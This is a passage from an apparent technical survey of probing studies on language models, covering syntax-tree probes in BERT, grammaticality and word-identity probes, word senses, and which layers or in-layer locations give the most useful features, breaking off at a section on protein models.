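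Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. They may have worked better because squared distances can match the distances in any tree exactly, if each link has its own axis. For example, with "pushed" at (0, 0, 0), "Mary" at (1, 0, 0), "boy" at (0, 1, 0) and "the" at (0, 1, 1), all six squared distances equal the tree distances. Ordinary distances cannot match the tree exactly when a verb has three dependents, because three points that are each 1 from the verb cannot all be 2 from one another.

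A second probe recovers the direction of each link. It learns a separate matrix that transforms each word's vector so that the vector's squared length approximates the word's depth in the parse tree. Here the depths are 0 for "pushed", 1 for "Mary" and "boy", and 2 for "the". In each linked pair, the deeper word is the dependent.

### BERT's best layers

Hewitt and Manning fitted these probes to each layer of ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, using the Penn Treebank. The last column shows how often the depth probe found the sentence's root, or main word.

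| Vectors | UUAS | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| ELMo layer 0 plus an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

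The links between words in a sentence's syntax tree are easiest to read at 58% of BERT-base's depth and 63% of BERT-large's. In BERT-large, layer 15 is slightly better for links and layer 16 for the tree's root, so even with one method, the best layer depends on which aspect of the tree is measured.

ELMo's layer 0 does worse than the simple chain because its vectors contain no information about word order. The untrained recurrent layer adds some of this information, and its trees mostly look like chains with small corrections. Training ELMo adds 17 points to the untrained layer's score. The gain from training BERT is uncertain because all the baselines use ELMo's embeddings.

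Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions that B could map to. Scores stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024. A linear map therefore needs only a fairly small part of the vector space for the tree. For comparison, embedding the tree of a single 25-word sentence exactly takes 24 dimensions.

The result extends beyond English. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) describes a study in which Chi and colleagues fitted structural probes to multilingual BERT in 11 languages. A probe fitted on one language beat the baselines on the others, by at least 6.9 points in the hardest setting, but a probe fitted on the test language always did better. The survey also reports that Vig and Belinkov, without training a probe, measured the share of GPT-2's attention that falls between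 words linked by a dependency. The match was closest in the fourth and fifth layers, and subject relations matched attention in higher layers than determiners and auxiliaries did.

### Links the probe misses

A probe's average score does not show which links it gets right. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two 32-layer autoregressive models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They tested the probes on web text and on 80,000 generated sentences.

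Accuracy fell sharply as the distance between linked words grew. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the link between subject and verb by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth in the tree also affected accuracy. For links whose upper word was ten levels down, the probe was about as accurate as the raw hidden states without any mapping.

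Accuracy depended more on the distance between a subject and its verb than on how deeply they were nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" form the most deeply nested subject–verb link, but the two words are adjacent. Accuracy was higher for such inner links than for the outer ones.

A single phrase between subject and verb could mislead the probe. An extended version of the probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link, tended to connect the verb to both nouns in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big". This error was somewhat less common with BERT-large than with the autoregressive models. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows a few sentences in which subject and verb stay close at BERT-large's layer 16 despite several nouns between them, but the predicted trees contain other mistakes, such as attaching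 "the" to a verb.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons why the probes do worse on long links. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probes may have learned a bias towards short links. The models may also encode long links badly, or in a form that no linear map can recover. Even so, the probes did far better than a baseline that uses only word order.

Probes could also use word meaning as a shortcut, since "chef" and "food" are likely to belong together in any sentence. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical sentences made of invented words. With one probe, the average UUAS of the BERT-type models fell by 15.4 points. Diego-Simón and colleagues, however, found that accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were. The two findings are compatible,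 because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech. Invented words may also disrupt the model itself, so the probe's reliance on meaning may not explain the whole drop.

### Constituency probes

A constituency probe identifies phrases instead of links. Zhao and colleagues used a method from Vilares and colleagues that turns the phrase tree into a series of numbers. For each pair of neighbouring words, the method finds the smallest phrase that contains both and records its depth in the tree. In "Mary pushed the boy", the smallest phrase is the whole sentence for "Mary" and "pushed" (depth 0), the verb phrase for "pushed" and "the" (depth 1), and the noun phrase for "the" and "boy" (depth 2). The probe predicts the change in depth from each pair to the next, here +1 and +1, and the researcher rebuilds the phrases from these changes.

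The example is fully right-branching, meaning each phrase consists of one word and everything after it. Guessing this shape for every sentence gives an F1 score below 40% on the Penn Treebank, so real sentences are much less regular.

Zhao and colleagues trained masked models on 10 million sentences that they generated from a probabilistic grammar of English. The sentences have realistic phrase structure but no coherent meaning, so the models could not learn to use meaning as a cue. A linear probe on the 12-layer model then predicted the changes in depth for real sentences with these accuracies:

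| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.6 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 79.9 |

Most of the gain comes from layer 1, and the curve is nearly flat from layer 3 or 4 onwards. The F1 scores for whole trees level off in the same way. The best linear score is 69.3%, and a model with only three layers reached 68.2%. The peak is in the middle, at layers 5 to 7, but the top layer is only 0.4 points lower. Selectivity, which corrects for memorised words, peaks later, at layer 9.

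Zhao and colleagues also explain why masked training might produce phrase structure. They prove that for text from such a grammar, the Inside–Outside algorithm, an established parsing method, gives the best possible predictions of masked words. But the transformer they construct to run the exact algorithm needs about two layers per word, or 50 for a 25-word sentence. They do not know how trained models do so well in three or four layers.

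Part of the answer may be that much of the tree can be predicted from neighbouring words. For example, "the" followed by a noun nearly always begins a noun phrase. A small multilayer probe scored 63.9% on the Penn Treebank when given the layer 0 vectors of a word and its two neighbours, but 39.3% when given those of the word and an end-of-sentence marker. Layer 0 vectors contain only the identities and positions of the words, yet the score with neighbours was within 8 points of the 71.3% that the same type of probe reached on the best layer with the word and the end marker. A single attention layer can add information about neighbouring words to a word's vector, which probably accounts for much of the jump at layer 1.

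The F1 score adds to this effect because it counts every phrase equally, and most phrases are short. In a perfectly balanced tree, half of them have two words. Zhao and colleagues cite results from Vilares and colleagues in which BERT's F1 was over 80% for two-word phrases, below 70% for five-word phrases and below 60% for ten-word phrases. The overall F1 could therefore level off at layer 4 even if scores for long phrases keep rising in later layers.

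Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, measured small and large structures separately, using dependency trees. They fitted structural probes to weighted mixes of layers 0 to l and calculated expected layers from the gains in UUAS (the share of dependency links recovered correctly) as l increased. They used single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The concert caused a major stir". In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside phrases, such as the one between "The" and "concert", had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents for all four sentence types tested.

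The pattern suggests that BERT assembles small phrases first. However, links to the main verb also tend to span more words, and that distance alone could explain why they appear in later layers. In GPT-2, links inside phrases and links to the main verb had similar expected layers. Someya and colleagues caution that their method cannot show how an autoregressive model builds structure from one word to the next.

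### What 337 papers report

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 2025. Fifty-six of the studies used probes to locate syntactic information, and they most often found it in the middle layers. Of 147 studies with probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information.

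The success rate is probably an overestimate, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. It also varied little between types of syntax, whereas the models' own accuracy varied clearly. Graichen and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents or uses a structure.

Many of the studies also test the same models and the same language. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the database, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 13% of the studies compare bidirectional models, such as BERT, with autoregressive ones. English is the only language in 69% of the papers and appears in 91%. The agreement on the middle layers therefore comes largely from repeated measurements of a few related models in one language, which makes it solid for English BERT but weaker as a general rule. In Finnish, which has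 case endings, some of the same information might be readable in earlier layers.

Graichen and colleagues found that the line between middle and upper layers was somewhat subjective and varied from study to study. Layer 16 is halfway up Mistral-7B but two thirds of the way up BERT-large, where one author might call it middle and another upper. Counting how often studies use labels like "middle" and "upper" can therefore support the claim that syntax tends to peak away from both ends of the network, but it cannot locate the peak more precisely.

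### Grammaticality

A probe can also test whether a sentence is grammatical without recovering its structure. Researchers have usually tested this by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "These dogs like to jump", than to an incorrect one, such as "These dogs likes to jump". But probability also depends on meaning and on how common the words are, so a correct sentence with an unusual meaning or rare words can be less probable than an ungrammatical one.

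Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found that probes generally distinguished original sentences from damaged copies best in the middle layers. They used 50,000 sentences from books and the Penn Treebank, and made the copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained logistic probes on the last token's hidden state in six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the layer using held-out damaged sentences, then tested its probe on separate benchmarks written by linguists.

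The probes separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' probabilities did on three English grammar benchmarks. The probabilities did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, so it is unlikely that the probes merely detected strange content.

The English probes also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, they scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time in Swedish, 70% in Japanese and 67% in Chinese. Scoring by probability achieved 66%, 59% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Probability did slightly better than the probes in Dutch when the test compared two nearly identical sentences, the setting that suits it best.

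Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It has no weights to optimise. The researchers average the vectors of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and those of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and take the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After subtracting the overall mean from a new vector x, they classify the sentence as grammatical if θ · x > 0.

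Li and Kim fitted the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences from another benchmark, each covering one kind of error. They counted a success only if the probe beat versions fitted on shuffled labels by at least 5 points. The probe succeeded on 13% of the sets with the smallest model and 94% with the largest.

In another experiment, the signal appeared at the word that revealed the error, such as "likes" in the example above, but not at the word before it. Probes fitted on one kind of error often worked on others, so they had not just learned the wording of one test.

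Li and Kim also checked whether the probes were detecting improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. They made probability a misleading cue by fitting the probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, and no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. The probes separated grammar from meaning less completely, since about 11% of them also succeeded on datasets about topics such as plausibility or truth, compared with 56% on other grammar datasets.

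These probes detect that something is wrong with a sentence, which requires much less information than reconstructing its full syntax tree. A probe can detect shuffling from unusual word sequences, and an agreement error from just the grammatical number of the subject and verb. Whether tree probes predict how well a model handles such errors is a separate question.

### Strongest in the middle, present elsewhere

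Li and Kim took all their vectors from the final hidden layer. They note that another layer might have given higher accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a middle one would have. Even so, Li and Kim could read grammaticality from the final layer of the larger models. Wang and colleagues also fitted probes to small random selections of numbers from all layers together. These probes still did clearly better than chance, which suggests that the signal is spread over most of the network.

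Graichen and colleagues note that studies typically describe syntax as encoded more strongly in the middle layers than elsewhere, not exclusively there. When each layer of BERT has its own structural probe, scores for recovering syntax trees decline in the upper layers, but they don't decline in Someya and colleagues' experiment, where the probe keeps access to the lower layers.

Further training can also change how probe scores vary across layers. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a method for feeding parse trees into Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The method raised structural-probe scores mainly in the lower and upper layers, possibly because the middle layers had less room to improve.

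A peak in probe scores at the middle layers is not evidence that the other layers lack the syntax tree. To argue that a layer has no linearly readable tree, a researcher would have to show that a probe on it scores no better than a suitable baseline, such as a tree that links each word to the next or a probe on an untrained network.

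## Words, meaning and the best layers in larger language models

Most evidence that syntax trees are easiest to recover from the middle layers comes from BERT and its close relatives. Research on newer and larger models has concentrated on other properties, such as which word a vector belongs to and which sense the word has. It has also examined which layer's vectors work best as input for another task.

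### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, in English, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. They used probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walks" and "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Inflection has far fewer classes than base form. There are thousands of base forms, so a probe that predicts the right one has in effect identified the word.

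Their linear probe identified the base form of English words with these accuracies:

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.906 | 0.827 | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.609 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
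| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

All 20 models tested in English scored lower for word identity at the last layer than at layer 0. The drop ranged from 7 points in OLMo-2-7B to 61 in DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.897 and 0.982 in every model at all five depths. Li and Subramani conclude that transformers keep inflection readable throughout and lose some word identity in exchange for compact vectors useful for prediction.

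The description of word identity as weakening with depth fits BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia best. In the newer Gemma-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models, word identity dips, partly recovers, and then declines again in the final layers. The probe's accuracy in these models was higher at 75% of the depth than at 50%, and it could still identify three out of four words from the last layer of Llama-3-8B.

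Training seems to cause much of the loss. Li and Subramani also probed saved copies of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. Early copies gave higher accuracy for word identity than later ones, while accuracy for inflection hardly changed. Further training to follow instructions made little difference to accuracy for either property. In Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy at the last layer from 0.749 to 0.783 for word identity and from 0.962 to 0.967 for inflection.

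### Word identity becomes less linear

A lower score for a linear probe can mean that the information has changed form. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the tests with their nonlinear probe, which has one hidden layer of 64 units. For inflection, the two probes usually scored within a point or two of each other. For word identity, the differences were much larger:

| Model | Linear, 50% depth | Nonlinear, 50% depth | Linear, last layer | Nonlinear, last layer |
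|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.665 | 0.808 | 0.507 | 0.629 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.671 | 0.817 | 0.530 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.610 | 0.901 | 0.599 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.796 | 0.857 | 0.749 | 0.568 |

The nonlinear probe's lead over the linear probe grew from 5 points at layer 0 of BERT-base to 16 points at 75% of the depth. It was 29 points halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B. Much of the word identity that the linear probe misses is therefore still in the vectors, but a single matrix cannot extract it.

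At the last layer of several models, however, the nonlinear probe did worse. Differences between the probes could explain this without the information there being more linear. The nonlinear probe reduces each vector to 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of base forms, whereas the linear probe can use all 4,096 numbers of a Llama-3-8B vector. The linear probe also has an exact solution, while the nonlinear one is fitted in small steps and can stop at a poor result. This probably happened with GPT-2 Small, where the nonlinear probe scored 0.075 at the last layer but 0.705 at 75% of the depth.

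### What selectivity adds

The fading of word identity also affects selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task. The effect is clearest in DeBERTa-v3-large. The control accuracy in the table is the inflection accuracy minus the selectivity.

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
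| Inflection | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| Control task for inflection | 0.660 | 0.511 | 0.427 | 0.316 | 0.274 |
| Selectivity for inflection | 0.279 | 0.471 | 0.545 | 0.644 | 0.681 |

In DeBERTa-v3-large, the probe for inflection is most accurate at 25% of the depth but most selective at the last layer. Between those two points, accuracy falls by 3 points on the real task and by 24 on the control task. Selectivity rises because the probe becomes less able to recognise individual words, as happened on a smaller scale between the two layers of ELMo. The rise shows that the probe's success depends less on recognising words at the last layer, but it isn't evidence that the model encodes inflection better there.

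Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the models have learned general rules, such as adding "-ed" to form the past tense. Selectivity for base forms was much lower, at most 0.18 in English and about zero in Chinese, and they conclude that models retrieve words by memorisation.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. A control task tests whether a probe can recognise a word and recall its label, and predicting a base form is nearly the same task. Chinese words hardly change form, so each word is its own base form. Replacing the base forms with random labels only renames the classes, so the two accuracies should be equal whatever the model has learned. In English, "walks" and "walked" share a base form but have separate random labels, which may explain why selectivity was slightly above zero.

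The nonlinear probe was usually less selective than the linear one. The gap in selectivity reached 0.12 for word identity in English and 0.23 for inflection. Li and Subramani infer that the nonlinear probe's extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. That is a good reason to prefer the linear probe for inflection, but the word-identity task itself requires memorising which vector belongs to which word.

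### Words that arrive in pieces

Word identity is not always easiest to read at layer 0. For Russian, the linear probe gave these accuracies with Qwen2.5-7B and with a small model from the Goldfish family, trained only on Russian:

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish Russian | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.758 | 0.710 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.315 | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.696 |

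The likely reason is that a vocabulary shared among many languages has to split more Russian words into fragments than one built for Russian alone, which has room for many whole words. The probe receives only the vector of a word's last fragment. At layer 0, this vector contains nothing about the earlier fragments, so the probe cannot distinguish the many Russian words that share an ending. In later layers, attention adds information from the earlier fragments, and a quarter of the way up the model, the probe identifies 96% of the words.

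Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B shows the same jump for French, from 0.541 to 0.943, and for German, from 0.480 to 0.942. In these languages, the first layers appear to assemble words before word identity starts to fade. The English result, where accuracy was already 0.916 at layer 0, partly reflects how well the vocabulary covers English.

### Word senses

The word "current" can refer to electricity, an ocean or a type of bank account. Its embedding is the same in each case, so any difference between the vectors at later layers, apart from the effect of word position, must come from context. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, use this to measure how far a layer separates the senses, without training a probe. They collect uses of a word from Wikipedia articles on different subjects and treat the subject as a stand-in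 for the sense. For each use i they compute a silhouette score:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from i to the other uses in its own subject, and b(i) is the average distance to the uses in the other subject. If a physics use of "current" is at an average distance of 0.2 from other physics uses and 0.5 from geography uses, its score is 0.6. A score near zero means the two subjects overlap.

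Marques and colleagues compare only two subjects at a time. With three or more, the standard formula uses only the nearest other subject to calculate b(i). If the example also included economics uses at a distance of 0.25, the score would fall to 0.2, even though physics and geography would be as far apart as before.

Their manual summarises two studies that locate word senses at different depths, but reports no results of its own. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the 32 layers of Llama-2 on the Word-in-Context task, in which a system must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They compared the word's two vectors by cosine similarity, after correcting for the tendency of all vectors in a layer to point in similar directions. Lexical meaning was clearest around layers 6 to 8, about 19% to 25% of the way through the model. In masked models, later layers are typically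 more informative.

This task is harder for an autoregressive model because a word's vector cannot reflect the words that follow it. The early peak in Llama-2 therefore measures how well the model separates senses using only the preceding words.

Scott and colleagues (2026) found a higher peak when they followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and became similar again by the last ones, even though the models' predictions for the two senses continued to diverge. The two studies' results need not conflict, since the first study measured how well similarity identifies matching senses, while Scott and colleagues measured the distance between chosen pairs of senses.

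The late convergence is a reason not to judge meaning by the overall similarity of vectors. Cosine similarity depends on every dimension, while the prediction may depend on small differences along a few directions. If the vectors become more alike in other directions, their cosine similarity can rise even as those differences grow. Marques and colleagues therefore recommend plotting every layer.

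Word senses also do not form groups that a simple clustering method could find. Marques and colleagues cite Mosolova and colleagues (2025), who tried to recover annotated senses by grouping the vectors of each word. None of their unsupervised methods beat the baseline of assigning all uses of a word to one group. This baseline is strong in ordinary text because many words occur mostly in one sense. A trained probe can still find a sense distinction that lies along a few directions in such vectors.

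In Acevedo and colleagues' study of DeepSeek-V3, sentence meaning followed a similar curve, and grammar and meaning were also available in the same layers. This and the results on inflection make it misleading to assign each kind of information to its own band of layers, although the ordering that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT might suggest doing so.

### A small study with opposite curves

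Two models of the same size can differ greatly in which layers give the highest probe accuracy on the same data. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) used 20 literal sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 with idioms, such as "bite the bullet". A logistic probe trained to tell the two apart reached its highest accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B, 97.5%, from layer 12 to layer 16, the top layer. On Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at layer 0 (85%) and fell to about chance at the top.

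Bollepally and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two models organise language in fundamentally different ways. But with 40 sentences, a single error changes accuracy by 2.5 points. The 85% accuracy at layer 0 must also come from noticeable differences in wording between the idiomatic and literal sentences, not from an understanding of idioms, because the averaged embeddings contain only the words themselves.

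Bollepally and colleagues also kept only the 15 dimensions at each layer that contributed most to the variation between sentences, and these need not be the ones that distinguish idioms. If Gemma-3-1B's upper layers encode the distinction between literal and idiomatic use in other dimensions, the probe could not find it. The model's average literal and average idiomatic vectors were farthest apart at layer 25, just before the output, where the probe did badly. That distance is only weak evidence of a clear distinction, because it also grows if the vectors get larger or more spread out.

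### Earlier layers as a source of features

Many users of a language model want a vector that summarises a text, for example to sort messages by topic, and they usually take it from the last layer. A 2019 study by Liu, Gardner and colleagues gave reason to doubt this choice. It compared layers as features for a range of language tasks and found that higher layers were more specialised for the training task in recurrent models, but that transformers showed no such steady trend.

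Skean and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to larger autoregressive models, masked models and state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They tested each layer's vectors on general text benchmarks and found that intermediate layers could outperform the last one on diverse tasks. They also assessed the vectors with measures from information theory. According to Marques and colleagues' summary, the way quality varied across layers depended more on the training objective than on whether the input was text or images; with some objectives the best vectors were in the middle of the network, and with others quality was more even across the layers.

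The evidence from image models is less consistent. According to Odonnat and colleagues, Skean and colleagues found intermediate layers useful in autoregressive image models, but the last layer was best in others, such as DINOv2. Other researchers have since found middle layers best in some non-autoregressive image models too. The choice of test data may explain part of the disagreement.

### Preparing the next token

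The most direct explanation for strong middle layers is that the upper layers specialise in predicting tokens. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* gives evidence from six OPT and Pythia models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a linear map from each layer's hidden state to the vocabulary and measured how well it predicted the next token. Prediction improved from layer to layer and was best at the last layer in every model.

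They then tested how well the same layers predicted human brain activity, a task far removed from the models' training. Three people had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in a brain scanner. A ridge regression predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a layer's hidden states for the words they had heard. The best layers were at 40% to 70% of the models' depth. A layer that was better at predicting the next token could therefore be worse at predicting brain activity.

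This fits an account that the study attributes to Lad and colleagues and to Skean and colleagues. On this account, a language model builds up abstract features of the text in its first half and gradually turns them into a prediction in its second half. The features from before this conversion may be more useful for classifying a text. The account also explains why the early layers do badly, since they have had little opportunity to combine words.

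The upper layers may retain other information even as prediction steadily improves, since preparing for the next token may only make earlier features harder to decode.

### Distance from the training task

If the top layers specialise in the training task, the advantage of earlier layers should be greatest for tasks that least resemble it. Odonnat and colleagues tested a version of this prediction on 15 image models and 18 image datasets. They measured each dataset's difficulty by the average error of probes on the models' last layers, and then how much accuracy rose when the probe used the best location in the network instead. Harder datasets tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between difficulty and gain.

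Two datasets show the range of gains from using the best location instead of the last layer. On photographs of flowers, the last layer of one DINOv2 model gave 99.6% accuracy, and the best location added only 0.1 points. On Quickdraw, a collection of rough drawings, the last layer gave 59.6% and the best location added 8.4 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a score of 99.6% leaves almost no room for improvement.

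Their test with damaged images avoids that comparison between datasets. They trained probes on normal photographs and tested them on copies with blur, noise and other damage. The best layer was earlier when the damage was more severe. Odonnat and colleagues also probed a model before and after training it further on the target data. Where the target data differed greatly from the original training data, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before the extra training but rose through to the top layer afterward. Joeres and colleagues saw the same change in protein models. The peak moved when the training task changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across datasets.

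### Compression and dimension

Another proposed cause is that middle layers compress the input, discarding surface details and keeping the abstract features that many tasks need. Whether they do depends on how compression is measured.

Li and Subramani used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. At layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it took 835 directions to account for 90% of the variation, but halfway through the model, one was enough. GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B showed the same drop. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number instead rose from 1,722 to 2,051, then fell to 1,119 at the last layer.

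The collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B probably comes from a few dimensions with enormous values, which dominate the total variation. Little information seems to be lost, since at the same depth the linear probe still identified inflection with an accuracy of 0.959 and the nonlinear probe identified base forms with an accuracy of 0.901. Middle layers can also be good without such a collapse, as they are in the Llama models.

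*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move between neighbouring vectors. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because an ant on it can move in only two independent directions. The estimates use 10,000 random passages of 20 words. By this measure, the vectors are most complex, and so least compressed, in the middle of the network.

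Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also predicted brain activity better. The rank correlation was 0.88 across the language models for the brain scans and 0.83 for recordings from electrodes on the brain. For next-token prediction error, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.31. When a statistical model of the scans included both measures, only intrinsic dimension mattered. In the smallest Pythia model, the relationship between intrinsic dimension and scan prediction was weak (0.33).

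These results favour the view that middle layers are useful because they contain many abstract features. Training the models to predict brain activity increased their intrinsic dimension and their semantic content, so the two are linked by more than occurring at the same depth. But intrinsic dimension counts the ways a layer's representations vary without identifying them, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the layer encodes topic, sense or anything else a user might need.

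### Scores inside a layer

Each layer contains several steps, so a probe can be attached at places other than the layer's output. Odonnat and colleagues compared eight locations in each layer, including the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules, the two normalisation steps and the residual stream. They fitted more than 144,000 probes, about 90,000 on image models and 54,000 on language models. The nine language models came from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. The tasks were 24 kinds of text classification in 31 languages.

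They measured each gain against a probe on the residual stream at the last layer:

gain(l, m) = accuracy(l, m) − accuracy(last layer, residual stream)

where l is the layer and m the location within it. This allowed them to compare the benefit of choosing a better layer with the benefit of choosing a better location inside it. The table shows the average accuracy over the 24 tasks at the last layer and the gains in percentage points. The second normalisation is the rescaling just before the feed-forward network.

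| Model | Last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Average of all nine models | 58.5 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

Moving down to 60% of the depth while staying on the residual stream gained only half a point on average and made Llama3 1B worse. Taking the vector after the second normalisation at the same depth gained about 2.4 points. This fixed choice recovered 86% of the possible gain on average, compared with 39% for the best residual-stream layer chosen for each model by test score.

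The exact depth mattered less than the location. After the second normalisation, the best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama3 and Gemma3 models. The 60% rule falls between these depths, and it beat the last layer in 78% of model-task pairs. Because it did not do so in every pair, anyone with enough labelled data for a task has reason to test several layers.

The result for normalisation is surprising because this step cannot add information. After attention has added its output to the residual stream, normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each dimension by a learned number. Its advantage must therefore come from the form of the vectors. One plausible reason is that Odonnat and colleagues pooled each text by averaging its token vectors. Without normalisation, a few tokens with very large vectors could dominate that average,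 and normalising them makes the tokens count more equally.

In image models, by contrast, the best location was usually inside the feed-forward network, just after its nonlinear function. It gave the highest accuracy in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, most often at the last layer. Part of this advantage may come from the size of the probe, which has more parameters to fit because these vectors are generally longer than the hidden state. This concern does not apply to the second normalisation in language models, whose output is the same length as the hidden state.

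Li and Subramani also compared attention outputs with the residual stream. Word identity was much harder to read from the attention outputs of the middle layers than from the residual stream, and inflection was somewhat harder. This is expected because an attention output contains only what one layer adds, while the stream also contains everything from earlier layers. Information can therefore remain easy to read in the stream even when attention contributes less of it.

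### The best layer and the place of computation

A probe may read a property best from a layer that did not compute it. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so a property computed at layer 5 may be easiest to read at layer 15, for example because later layers have reduced something that interfered with it. Normalisation alone can raise a probe's score by several points, even though it computes nothing new about the text.

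The rise of a curve locates the computation better than its peak does. With Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe for German inflection had these accuracies:

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.744 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.935 |

The score peaks at 75% of the depth, but it is only 0.1 points higher there than at 25%, so a user looking for good features could use either layer. The 20-point rise before the 25% mark is more informative because it shows that the last fragment of a word gains most of its readable information about inflection in the first quarter of the network.

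This rise may occur because the first layers work out the word's grammatical form from its context, or because attention copies in the earlier fragments and the probe learns to predict the label from them. Voita and Titov's experiment with ELMo showed that an untrained network with random weights also copies some context, so probing an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B would show how much of the rise requires learned weights.

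## Where protein models encode three-dimensional structure

Models such as ESM-2 train only on protein sequences, not on the coordinates of folded proteins. Yet simple probes can recover much of the contact map, the list of residue pairs that lie close together in the fold. This is possible because contacts leave statistical traces in sequences, and these traces help a model predict hidden residues.

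### Co-evolution

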